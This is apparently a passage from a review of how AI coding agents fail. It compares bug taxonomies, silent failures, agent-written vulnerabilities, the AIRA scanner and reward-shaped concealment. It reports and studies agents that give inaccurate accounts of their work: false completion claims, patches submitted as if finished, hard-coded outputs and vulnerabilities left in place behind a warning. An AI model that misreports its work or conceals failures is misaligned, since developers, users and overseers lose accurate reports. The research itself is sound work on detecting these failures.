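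Dou and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean code that makes no sense as an answer to the task, such as a function that should test whether a number is divisible by 11 but does unrelated sums with its digits. They classify a call to a function that does not exist as a "missing definition", whereas Tambon and colleagues call it a "hallucinated object". Because the two studies define hallucination differently, their hallucination rates are not comparable.

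A script assigned the primary types from Python's error messages in order of priority, so a program was given a functional bug label only if it had no syntax or runtime bug. Then 22 people with software engineering backgrounds assigned the secondary types. They based each label on the first piece of erroneous code, because a language model writes each piece of code based on what came before, so later mistakes may result from the first one.

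For functional bugs, Python reports only that a check has failed, so GPT-4 suggested three possible causes for each. Dou and colleagues tested whether these suggestions helped people label bugs in 100 programs. At the finest level of detail, people without the suggestions chose the right label 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% for people who had them. Accuracy was therefore lower with the suggestions, although the researchers conclude that they improved it. The researchers also noticed that a few people relied on the suggestions instead of analysing the code.

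### How labelling rules change the counts

Suppose the task is to return the average price in a list, ignoring zeros and rounding to the nearest cent. A model writes this:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    count = len(prices)
    return round_price(sum(prices) / count)
```

For the list 10, 0, 20, the answer should be 15. The second line is wrong because it counts three prices instead of two. The third line calls `round_price`, which is undefined, so Python stops with an error. If a programmer defines `round_price`, the function runs and returns 10.

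| Rule | Runtime bugs | Functional bugs |
|---|---|---|
| One label, with runtime errors taking priority | 1 | 0 |
| One label, for the first erroneous line | 0 | 1 |
| A label for every error | 1 | 1 |

Dou and colleagues' script would assign the primary type first, so they would count a program with both a runtime bug and a functional bug as a runtime bug. Tambon and colleagues would label both. Across a collection of such programs, functional bugs could make up none, half or all of the bugs counted, depending on the rule.

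A repair experiment by Dou and colleagues suggests that runtime errors often hide functional ones. They asked GPT-4 to fix 120 of its own failed programs, given the error messages and the list of bug types. After one round, 23% of the programs with runtime bugs passed their tests, and another 46% ran but gave wrong results. GPT-4 may have introduced some of those functional bugs during the repair, so 46% probably overestimates the share of programs that had them originally.

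The order of priority can also make a better model look worse. Dou and colleagues built a second benchmark from 140 functions in GitHub projects that began in 2024. On this benchmark, 37.1% of GPT-4's programs had functional bugs, compared with 35.0% for the weaker model StarCoder-2. But a program could be counted as having a functional bug only if it had no syntax or runtime bug, and more of GPT-4's programs met that condition. Among the programs that met it, 46% of GPT-4's gave wrong results, compared with 53% of StarCoder-2's.

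### Which types dominate

On the three benchmarks of programming exercises, functional bugs were the largest group for every model, except that StarCoder-2 had more runtime bugs on the hardest benchmark. This was mostly because its functions left out an input that the task required. Most functional bugs were misunderstanding or logic errors. On the 140 GitHub functions, runtime bugs slightly outnumbered functional ones for three of the seven models. Real projects use more complicated inputs, such as multidimensional arrays, and the models often got the arrays' shapes wrong.

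The survey by Gao and colleagues covered 72 studies in December 2025 and has since grown to 126, published up to June 2026. It merges their bug types into six groups. Functional bugs appear in 106 studies, stability bugs (poor reliability, performance or maintainability) in 75, syntax bugs in 61, system bugs such as memory errors in 37, bugs in test code in 12, and bugs with too little description to classify in 10. Each study counts once per group, whether it found one syntax error or a thousand. The counts reflect what researchers have reported and are only a rough guide to how often each type occurs.

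Merging the schemes also moves bugs between groups. The survey has no group for runtime bugs, so it spreads them over several others. One of its examples, a function by GPT-3.5, should check whether all the keys in a dictionary are lower-case strings or all are upper-case. It contains this line:

```python
if keys[0].islower():
```

If the first key is a number, the program crashes, because numbers have no `islower`. Gao and colleagues classify this as a semantic bug, in their functional group. Dou and colleagues' script would have classified it as a runtime bug, and Tambon and colleagues might have called it a missing corner case. The survey also includes a function that calls itself forever, which it classifies as a memory bug in the system group. Under Dou and colleagues' scheme, it would be another runtime bug.

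Gao and colleagues see signs that simple errors become rarer as models improve, while logic errors persist. They advise caution because researchers have studied some models far more than others. Models from the GPT family appear in 108 of the 126 studies, and the newest general-purpose GPT model covered is GPT-4o. Only one study covers the coding agent Claude Code. The survey is therefore much better evidence about models that complete single functions than about agents that build whole programs.

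### Broken, missing and misleading

The categories in both taxonomies do not match the distinction between broken and missing functionality. Under the working definition, a single function that crashes on every input counts as missing functionality because the required behaviour never happens, even though its code exists and most people would call it broken.

| Class | Tambon and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
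|---|---|---|
| Broken functionality | Misinterpretation, missing corner case, prompt-biased code, non-prompted consideration | Functional bugs, faulty boundary checks, timeouts on large inputs |
| Missing functionality | Syntax error, incomplete generation; also hallucinated object, wrong attribute and wrong input type if every input causes a crash | Syntax bugs; also missing definition, library misuse and incorrect argument if every input causes a crash |
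| Misleading output | None | None |

A "missing corner case" is broken functionality, because the function lacks a piece of code but still works for most inputs. "Silly mistake" does not fit in the table, because it describes how the code looks and might not affect its behaviour. Sorting the other nine patterns this way puts about half of Tambon and colleagues' labels under broken functionality and up to 40% under missing functionality.

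The last row is empty mainly because of how the researchers designed their studies. They studied single functions, which usually return a value to other code and have no screen, success message or progress report. The tests compare that value with the expected one, so a function that prints "Saved" without saving anything fails in the same way as one that prints nothing. Nobody relies on the result, and the people who label the code already know that it has failed, which a user would not.

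Tambon and colleagues warn that code can look correct and "deceive" inexperienced users. They mean the general impression that the code works, which the working definition excludes.

Some of the bugs would probably count as misleading in a finished application. Dou and colleagues describe programs that a model wrote only to match the task's sample inputs and outputs, ignoring what the function was for. In an extreme case, a function for adding up a shopping cart might always return the total from the example. If a shop displayed that hard-coded total, it would be misleading. In both taxonomies, the bug is classified only as a misunderstanding or an over-reliance on the prompt.

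### Invented objects and unfinished functions

Hallucinated objects are a borderline case. One of Tambon and colleagues' examples is a function that should convert file paths into search patterns. Codex's whole answer was this line:

```python
return [find_path_to_glob(x) for x in find_paths]
```

Tambon and colleagues found that when models struggled with a task, they sometimes called a nonexistent helper function that would supposedly do the whole task, usually with a name made from words in the prompt. For example, a line that calls `find_path_to_glob` looks like a complete solution, but the function does not exist.

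When generated code calls an undefined helper function, a user who runs it gets a crash and no false claim, as with an invented library, but a developer who reads the call first may think the helper exists elsewhere in the project. This mistake seldom lasts long, because most editors underline undefined names and the first run fails. Gao and colleagues avoid the classification problem by treating hallucination as a possible cause of many kinds of bugs rather than as a separate kind. That seems sensible, but few of the studies they reviewed report explicitly whether hallucination caused a bug.

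Incomplete generation covers two situations that affect users very differently. If the model stops in the middle of a line, Python can't run the program, so the defect is obvious. If the model fills a function with only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, the function runs without an error. A program that calls an empty `save_settings` function could then display "Settings saved" when nothing was saved, so the missing functionality would also produce misleading output.

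The unfinished `print("Overwriting" +` in the table of patterns comes close to being misleading output. The function should write a configuration file, but CodeGen stopped partway through a message about replacing the old one. If it had stopped just after the message, the function would have printed that it was overwriting the file but left the file unchanged. Both versions would fail a test that checks the file's contents, and both would probably count as incomplete generation.

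### Defects outside the sample

This kind of study is good at explaining known failures. Each case comes with a reference solution and at least one failed test, and the functions are short enough that a person can trace most errors to a particular line. Tambon and colleagues could therefore distinguish code that solved the wrong problem from code that solved the right one but mishandled an unusual input, which is impossible from a pass rate alone.

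But a function enters the sample only if it fails a test, so the results depend on which tests somebody wrote. One of Dou and colleagues' examples is a function that should join the numbers in a list, turning 1, 2, 3 into 123. The faulty version multiplies its running result by ten and adds the next number:

```python
result = result * 10 + digit
```

The function gives the right answer for 1, 2, 3, the only example in the task, but for 1, 23 it gives 33 instead of 123. If the hidden tests had used only single digits, the function would have passed and the bug would not have appeared in the taxonomy. Dou and colleagues' GitHub functions had an average of 4.9 tests each, which is few for catching errors of this kind. The tests can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite research that found incorrect tests, gaps in coverage and faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, one of the most widely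 used benchmarks.

Defects that arise between parts of a program are also outside the sample. Tambon and colleagues left out functions that depend on the rest of a project, and Dou and colleagues left out those that use a project's private code or are longer than 100 lines. Both choices make the comparison between models fairer, since a model should not fail for lack of information, but they exclude much of what can go wrong in an application. For example, a function that calculates a discount can pass every test even if the checkout page never uses the number it returns.

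## Failures that tests and completion signals do not show

A failure is silent only relative to a particular test, monitor or person that might have noticed it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own code, an agent running the model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every test the agent could see, but it gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Only 2 of the visible tests involved floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones, so anyone relying on the visible tests would have missed the failure.

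A silent failure alone is not misleading output, because a passing test shows only that certain inputs gave the expected results. It becomes misleading output if there is also a false claim of success, for example in an on-screen message or the agent's report.

Researchers find silent failures by running a weak check and a stronger one on the same code, then counting the cases where only the stronger check detects a problem.

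### Submitted patches and patches that work

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) uses a weak check, whether an agent submitted a patch (a set of changes to existing code), and a stronger one, the project's test suite. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests for fixes and changes in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the request and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests used to check its patch. Mehta chose 50 tasks, ten from each of five projects, and ran each of four models five times on every task, for a total of 250 runs per model.

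| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five patches and no success | Silent semantic failure rate | Failed runs that submitted a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% | About 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% | 99% |

The last column is not in Mehta's paper but follows from the submission and success rates.

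GPT-5 had the highest submission rate and Gemini the lowest, but Gemini passed the tests more often than GPT-5. With 50 tasks, Gemini's lead could be due to chance, since the plausible ranges for their success rates overlap heavily (42–56% for Gemini and 36–52% for GPT-5). The gap between GPT-5's 100% submission rate and its 44% success rate is far too large to be due to chance.

Mehta defines a silent semantic failure as a task on which all five runs submit a patch and none passes the tests. It is "semantic" because the patch is well-formed code that does the wrong thing. The rate is the share of failed runs that come from such tasks:

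rate = (tasks with five submissions and no success × 5) / all failed runs

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 19 × 5 = 95 failed runs. It failed 139 of its 250 runs, so its rate is 95/139, or 68%.

Mehta describes this as the share of failures that submission counts miss, but that share is larger. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so counting submissions would miss all 139 failures. Mehta's rate leaves out the 44 that came from tasks GPT-5 solved at least once. An operator without tests would see five patches for each task and could not tell which ones worked. The last column of the table therefore better measures what a submission count misses, while Mehta's rate measures how much of the failure is consistent. Consistency matters because people often take it as a sign of reliability.

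### Whether agents repeat the same mistake

Mehta argues that when five patches to the same task fail, they repeat one error rather than contain five different ones, because they resemble each other. The patches in GPT-5's silent semantic failures had an average text similarity of 0.27, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks.

That comparison is weak because any two patches for the same bug, right or wrong, will probably change the same part of the code. Across all tasks, GPT-5's patches for the same task had an average similarity of 0.29. If both figures use the same measure, its consistently wrong patches were no more alike than its patches in general. The same is true of Gemini and Llama, but not of Claude.

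The overlap between models is better evidence that the failures are not only random error. All four models failed the same eight tasks in every run, and seven of those tasks were silent semantic failures for at least three models. Mehta calls these tasks "interpretation traps", where the obvious reading of the request leads away from the real fix.

One of Mehta's examples suggests another explanation. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, automatically converted certain data into a special type when a user added it to a table. The human fix removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change, and GPT-5 made the same choice. Mehta classifies this as a misreading.

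But the original request, which Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin* reproduces, proposes adding a warning first and then removing the conversion in version 5.2. *Asking What Matters* (2026) lists both steps among the information in the task and notes that the reference solution removes the conversion. The models had therefore completed the first step. Whether they failed depends on which version the developers wanted the patch for, so the test result could reasonably count as a false alarm.

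### Prompts and bugs that no longer exist

Mehta also tested whether better instructions would help. When the agents were told to explain their understanding of the bug before editing anything, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its success rate barely changed, at 44.0%, although its silent semantic failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. This result is not very surprising, because an agent that misunderstands the bug will write a test that fits its misunderstanding.

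In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before giving the agent the old bug report, so the right response was to submit nothing. On ten tasks with five runs each, every model submitted a needless patch in at least 60% of runs.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with 200 tasks and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation, whereas Mehta counted any patch that was not empty, so the results don't show that newer models are better.

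When the prompt told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug and to change nothing if it was gone, the model correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered the figure to 47.5%. However, the prompt with both instructions also led the model to make fewer necessary changes. When the code contained an incorrect fix, the model changed it in only about 6% of cases, compared with about 23% under the ordinary prompt.

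If agents often submit patches when there is nothing to fix, a submitted patch is poor evidence that they fixed something. A needless patch isn't necessarily a defect, though, since the program may work as well as before.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced all four that Mehta tested, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats Mehta's results as directional evidence, not as a general estimate of failure rates. The best models' success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, also rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

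On harder work, agents still often finish without succeeding. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of steps, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 51% and Grok 4.7 failed 86%. Across the benchmark, agents reported completion without mentioning any shortcoming in 52% of failed steps and 73% of successful ones. If half of all steps succeeded, such a report would raise the chance that a step had succeeded from 50% to only 58%. The share of failed steps reported this way ranged from 26% for Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7.

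Completion signals can also miss successes. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found 25 runs that did not count as valid completions because they ended abnormally, even though the agent had fixed the problem.

### Whether submitting a patch claims success

Mehta calls the failing patches confident, but the submission rate measures only how often runs ended with a patch. It is debatable whether ending with a patch amounts to a claim of success.

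People normally hand in work when they think it is finished, so a developer who receives a patch in answer to a bug report will probably assume that it fixes the bug. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) similarly treats a completion signal as a claim of success. In one of its test environments, agents signal completion through a database entry instead of a closing message, and the study counts a false success when that signal contradicts the actual state of the system. By this measure, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that gave explicit completion signals.

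However, if an agent can only submit a patch or keep working until it runs out of steps, submitting implies little about whether the patch works. Some researchers therefore record stopping and claims of success separately. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, an agent ends its run when it has finished or cannot continue, and a separate field records whether it claims success. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) likewise does not treat the absence of a completion signal as a positive claim.

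*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) counts a failure as silent only if the agent explicitly says it is done. In the study, agents wrote code for mechanical parts, and a program measured the parts. In 14.1% of single attempts, the agent claimed to be done but the part was wrong. This fell to 3.2% when the agent had to see measurements of its final part before claiming completion. Because these failures include a false claim, they would also count as misleading output.

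The working definition favours the narrower view because it excludes the general implication that an output is correct. A faulty patch with no message is therefore a silent failure, but adding the message "All tests pass" makes it misleading if any tests fail. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents explicit false claims of this kind, but Mehta's rates do not separate them from submissions with no message.

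### Security weaknesses in code that passes its tests

A program can do everything its users ask and still leave their data unprotected, so ordinary tests are particularly poor at detecting security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* tested seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks from two collections, one of short pieces of insecure code and one of real vulnerabilities from open-source projects. Each framework attempted every task, which gave 1,030 usable results. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

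Each result went through four checks: whether Python could read it, whether it passed the available functional tests, whether static analysis found a serious weakness, and how high it scored on a formula that estimates the risk of attack. A result became a candidate if it passed the first two checks but failed at least one of the others. This produced 252 candidates. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected about a third as false alarms and kept 170, of which 39 were partial cases with less direct evidence of a weakness. They then sorted the 170 into three groups:

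| Group | What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a protection that the task required | 82 | 48.2% |
| Introduction | Added a weakness that the original code did not have | 52 | 30.6% |
| Inadequacy | Attempted a protection that does not fully work | 36 | 21.2% |

In about half of the omissions, the agent failed to replace an unsafe function, often while making superficial changes such as renaming variables. Most of the introduced weaknesses were in configuration, some of it in extra files the agents generated, which functional tests may never check.

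Under the working definition, an omitted protection is missing functionality and an inadequate one is broken functionality. An introduced weakness is usually broken functionality too, because the program permits something it should prevent. None of the groups is misleading output in itself.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the usable results. This share is not an estimate of how often agents leave such weaknesses, because the researchers chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular patterns and tested only one old model. The counts show which kinds of failure exist and roughly how common each was in this collection.

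Functional tests missed these weaknesses. Some of the frameworks also have one AI agent review another's work, but these reviewers rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases. Different frameworks tended to fail on the same tasks. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, which accounts for 107 of the 170 cases. This overlap may come from the tasks themselves or from the model the frameworks share.

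### Vulnerabilities sorted by cause

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied whole applications instead of patches. They searched GitHub for traces of the coding tools Claude Code and Lovable and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the code. This criterion measures who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it, so it differs slightly from the usual meaning of vibe coding.

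Of these, 984 were web applications publicly accessible online, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200. AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and testing whether an attacker could exploit each weakness, two researchers independently confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical.

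Ordinary use is a poor way to find security defects, since people can use an application for months without noticing that it lets strangers read their data. Deng and colleagues had no matching sample of human-written applications, so their 91.0% figure does not show that AI-written applications are less secure.

They sorted the vulnerabilities by cause, not by what was wrong with the code:

- **Memory defects** (160, or 13.5%): the agent lost track of a security task, for example by adding an access check to new pages but not to existing ones.
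- **Objective defects** (274, or 23.1%): the agent put a working demonstration or a quick fix ahead of security.
- **Knowledge defects** (752, or 63.4%): the agent or the user did not recognise a security requirement, or the agent relied on a false technical assumption. In 658 of these cases, the code broke a rule that the user's request had not spelled out.

Suppose a page lacks a necessary access check. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* would classify this as an omission if the task called for the check. Under Deng and colleagues' scheme, it would be a memory defect if a comment promised to add the check later, an objective defect if the agent had removed the check to get rid of an error, and probably a knowledge defect if nothing suggested that anyone had thought of it. The finished page could behave identically in all three cases.

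Researchers can therefore identify causes only from the traces they leave. Deng and colleagues attributed just nine vulnerabilities to insecure instructions from the user, and say they could identify these only when the instruction survived in the project's files. Two researchers agreed well on the initial labels (kappa 0.82), but both read the same comments and history, so their agreement does not confirm what led the agent to write the code.

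A few of the vulnerabilities also come close to misleading output. One application passed login credentials through a function called `encrypt` that only rewrote them in an easily reversible format. A developer who read the name would wrongly conclude that the credentials were encrypted. Another application called a nonexistent encryption function, and its error handling let it continue without effective encryption. This is the same kind of fault as the swallowed exception in `balance`.

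Deng and colleagues tested what might prevent such vulnerabilities by recreating the conditions behind 70 of them and running agents based on GPT-5.6 models. With a short, non-expert prompt, the vulnerability reappeared in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, perhaps because the agent followed the instructions more literally. A general reminder may work better here than in Mehta's experiment because the agent often needs to apply a standard precaution rather than reinterpret the request.

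In about a fifth of the runs that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agents recognised the risk but left the vulnerability in place, often adding only a warning or a code comment. A developer who reads the warning learns of the weakness, but the application's users still see no sign of it.

### When the stronger instrument is wrong

All these studies show a gap between the results of two measures, but they do not show that the gap misled anyone. Mehta's patches went to an automatic test program, and no developer had to decide whether to trust them. The gap also does not show that the stronger measure is right.

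In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the reviewed tasks. Some tests required a specific function name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out.

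This is a serious problem for the silent semantic failure rate. If a test rejects correct solutions, a competent agent can submit five good patches and fail five times, which is the pattern Mehta counts. The 59.4% applies to tasks selected for their difficulty, not to the whole benchmark, but tasks that a model fails five times in a row are likely to be difficult. Mehta accepts that the tests are imperfect but does not estimate how many of the failures were correct patches.

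Tests can also be too weak to detect defects. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, including some whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

The choice of measurement method can greatly change a result. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured how much of a patch is unnecessary. With tests alone, 33% of the code units in human developers' patches appeared unnecessary, compared with 3% under a stricter method.

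When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the measurements in their stronger instrument and regraded 519 attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The first version had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set. They also had a mechanical engineer judge a sample of parts without seeing the instrument's results. Excluding one task with an ambiguous description, the engineer accepted 3 of the 18 sampled parts that the instrument had counted as silent failures.

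## Scanning source code for concealed failure

A test can reveal a swallowed exception only if it triggers the exception. A scanner can find the handler that discards the exception by reading the source code, without running the program. It needs a rule about which patterns are suspicious, but not the program's expected result. Parris built a scanner of this kind, AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit), to look for violations of failure truthfulness.

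### How a rule finds a swallowed exception

A scanner first parses the code, which means turning the text into a syntax tree that shows which statements sit inside which others. Parris's example function `process`, which returns "ok" after a failed save, has roughly this tree:

```
function process(data)
└─ try
   ├─ normal path
   │  ├─ call persist(data)
   │  └─ return {"status": "ok"}
   └─ handler for Exception
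      ├─ call log.warning("persist_failed")
      └─ return {"status": "ok"}
```

A rule can find the problem in four steps:

1. Find every exception handler in the tree.
2. Check which exceptions it catches. `Exception` covers almost every error, so this handler is a broad one.
3. Look inside the handler for a `raise` statement, which would pass the error on. There isn't one, so the handler swallows the exception.
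4. Compare what the handler returns with what the normal path returns. Both return "ok", so the function reports success even when the save fails.

AIRA parses Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files because a text search for `except Exception` would find the handler but could not easily determine whether a `raise` several lines further down belongs to it. Text matching is a fallback for JavaScript and TypeScript.

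The first three steps would also flag this code, which is usually harmless:

```python
try:
    os.remove(temp_file)
except Exception:
    pass
```

Ignoring an error when deleting a temporary file is harmless if another program has already deleted the file. But the syntax tree for that code has the same shape as the tree for code that ignores an error and loses a customer's order, so the shape does not indicate how much the operation matters.

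The rule can also miss defects, because some functions return `False` when they fail instead of raising an exception. Parris's full version of `process` stores the value that `persist` returns but never checks it, so `process` would also return "ok" after that kind of failure. Detecting this requires reading `persist`, which is often in another file, and Parris acknowledges that AIRA is weaker at reasoning across files than within one.

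### AIRA's 15 checks

Parris lists the checks ungrouped, but they fall roughly into those that catch concealed failures, those that catch ambiguous results, and those that catch other risks. The severity ratings below come from Parris's scan of six enterprise systems.

| Group | Check | What the code does | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Success integrity | Returns success after a critical failure | High |
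| Concealment | Audit integrity | Loses audit records without stopping | High |
| Concealment | Exception suppression | Swallows exceptions | Varies |
| Concealment | Startup integrity | Fails to start properly but carries on | High |
| Ambiguity | Confidence misrepresentation | Presents degraded output with no sign of how reliable it is | Medium |
| Ambiguity | Return contracts | Uses an empty value for both "nothing there" and "failed" | Medium |
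| Ambiguity | Background tasks | Starts tasks that nothing supervises | Medium |
| Ambiguity | Distributed fallback | Scatters substitute values through the program | Low |
| Ambiguity | Source-to-output lineage | Produces output with no traceable origin | Human review |
| Other risks | Bypass paths | Lets a setting switch off a safeguard | High |
| Other risks | Environment safety | Relaxes safety outside the live system | High |
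| Other risks | Determinism | Makes decisions with settings that vary from run to run | High |
| Other risks | Retries | Repeats a write without preventing duplicates | High |
| Other risks | Test coverage | Has fewer tests for failures than for successes | Varies |
| Other risks | Parallel logic | Handles the same case differently in different places | Human review |

Three of the checks cover problems close to misleading output. Success integrity covers false reports of success, lineage covers false or missing sources, and confidence misrepresentation covers cases such as a substitute result that looks like the normal one. AIRA leaves the lineage check to people and marks it "unknown" in every scan, so none of Parris's counts include invented data sources. It also marks parallel logic as unknown. Parris advises treating an unknown result in a critical system as a failure until a person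 has checked it.

Parris's main comparisons count only high-severity findings, so the severity ratings affect the results. Confidence misrepresentation is always rated medium and is therefore excluded. A repeated payment or a setting that turns off a safeguard can be counted even if the program hides nothing.

### From six systems to matched files

In the first study, AIRA scanned the software in which Parris noticed the problem, six enterprise systems that developers were building with AI tools. It produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, and 1,522 of the findings were of high severity. One system accounted for 85% of the findings. Exception suppression was the most common type, with 1,239 findings, followed by confidence misrepresentation with 715.

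These figures are weak evidence about AI-written code in general. The study included no human-written code for comparison, and Parris designed the checks after seeing these patterns in the same systems, so a high count is unsurprising. Parris also left out a seventh system because its developers had already repaired many known errors. Parris therefore treats the study as a description of one environment and relies on two later comparisons for evidence about AI and human code.

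The first comparison was a pilot with 300 files from coding agents' pull requests and 300 from projects last changed before 2022. Each group was split equally among JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The second comparison used 955 files per group, matched by language and file size. Its human files came from pull requests with no sign of AI involvement. The table gives high-severity findings per file.

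| | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Matched, AI | Matched, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All files | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

In the pilot, the AI files had 1.32 times as many high-severity findings as the human files, but the human files had more findings overall, 279 compared with 252.

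The human TypeScript files had twice as many high-severity findings as the AI files, the reverse of the overall pattern. Parris traced this to a single file, which contained 22 of the 32 human findings. Without it, the human rate falls from 0.32 to 0.10, below the AI rate. The human TypeScript files came from only six projects, so one project could easily dominate the results.

Removing that one file, out of 600, would also raise the pilot's overall ratio from 1.32 to about 2.05. A fair test would remove the most extreme files from both groups, since a few AI files might account for much of the JavaScript result. Parris reports the effect of removal only for the human TypeScript file.

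To deal with this weakness, Parris took at most four human files from any project in the matched comparison. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.80. The AI rate was higher in all three languages.

This is better evidence than the pilot, but it has its own weaknesses. The 955 AI files came from only 135 projects, an average of about seven each, so the limit of four files per project cannot have applied to them. The human files came from 279 projects. A few unusual projects could therefore affect the AI results more than the human results, and Parris does not report how the findings are distributed across projects. The AI files in both comparisons came from the same dataset of pull requests, yet the rate for Python rose from 0.11 in the pilot to 0.293, so the result evidently depends a lot on which files are sampled.

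Parris also did not match the files by what they do. Code that communicates with servers or saves data needs more exception handling than code that does arithmetic, and agents may work more often on the first kind. On the other hand, some of the "human" files might contain AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

### Which checks show the excess

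The results for individual checks are much less uniform than the headline. Parris gives six of them for the matched comparison:

| Check | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exception suppression | 263 | 185 |
| Environment safety | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Confidence misrepresentation | 43 | 45 |
| Distributed fallback | 33 | 35 |
| Return contracts | 30 | 32 |

Only exception suppression was much more common in the AI files. The human files did worse on background tasks, which can also fail without anyone noticing, and the two groups were about the same on confidence misrepresentation, distributed fallback and return contracts. Parris takes these mixed results as a sign that the scanner does not simply flag more of everything in AI code, which seems right.

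These counts are probably the number of files that failed each check, not the number of findings. In the six-system scan, every low-severity finding came from the distributed fallback check. The matched AI files have 65 low-severity findings but only 33 failures on that check, which makes sense if some files had several findings. If so, 28% of the AI files and 19% of the human files contained at least one suppressed exception, a ratio of 1.42 compared with 1.80.

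The rest of the headline excess must come from AI files with several findings each or from checks that the table leaves out. The missing checks include success integrity and audit integrity, which are always high severity and are two of the most direct checks for concealment. They could account for much of the difference or almost none of it.

The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that files attributed to AI contain more code that a scanner flags as high-risk, at least partly because of swallowed exceptions. It does not show that AI-written software misleads its users more often. A swallowed exception may lead to a false "Saved" message, a blank screen or no effect that anyone would care about. The published check that comes closest to measuring misleading output found no difference.

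Parris counts swallowed exceptions per file. If agents put more operations inside `try` blocks than people do, they will write more bad handlers per file even if the proportion of bad handlers is the same. Counting swallowed exceptions per handler would show whether the proportion differs.

### Whether training rewards hidden failure

Parris explains the pattern with the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, the idea that training leads models to write code that hides its failures. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely.

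The hypothesis holds only if graders penalise crashes more than quiet failures, training on those grades makes hidden failure more common, and this increase explains the excess in real code.

Automatic graders, which run a program and score it, provide direct evidence for the first premise. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a reward of +1 for passing all the tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for code that does not compile. Suppose a program crashes because a request fails. Catching the exception and returning zero would raise its score from −0.6 to −0.3, although the answer would still be wrong. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, use a similar scale, with 0.05 for a program that crashes, 0.10 for one that gives a wrong answer and at least 0.15 for a correct one. They score failures differently because models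 learn slowly if every failure gets the same score, and a program that runs is usually closer to working than one that crashes.

Many training systems use a simpler reward that gives credit only for passing the tests. This reward still favors returning a default value over crashing, even though a crash and a wrong answer score the same, because a default such as zero will occasionally be right by luck and a crash never passes an ordinary test. Tests that require the program to raise an error would reverse this incentive, so its direction depends largely on whether the test writers included any.

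A similar effect appears outside programming. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a small language model trained to play Minesweeper with a reward only for winning made errors in 17.0% of games, mostly in the second half. Once a win looked unlikely, a safe move earned no reward, while a risky one still might. Giving half credit for a safe fallback reduced the error rate to 6.0% and raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%. Rewarding honest failure can also make a model give up too often. With a different training method, the same half credit led the model to take the fallback every time.

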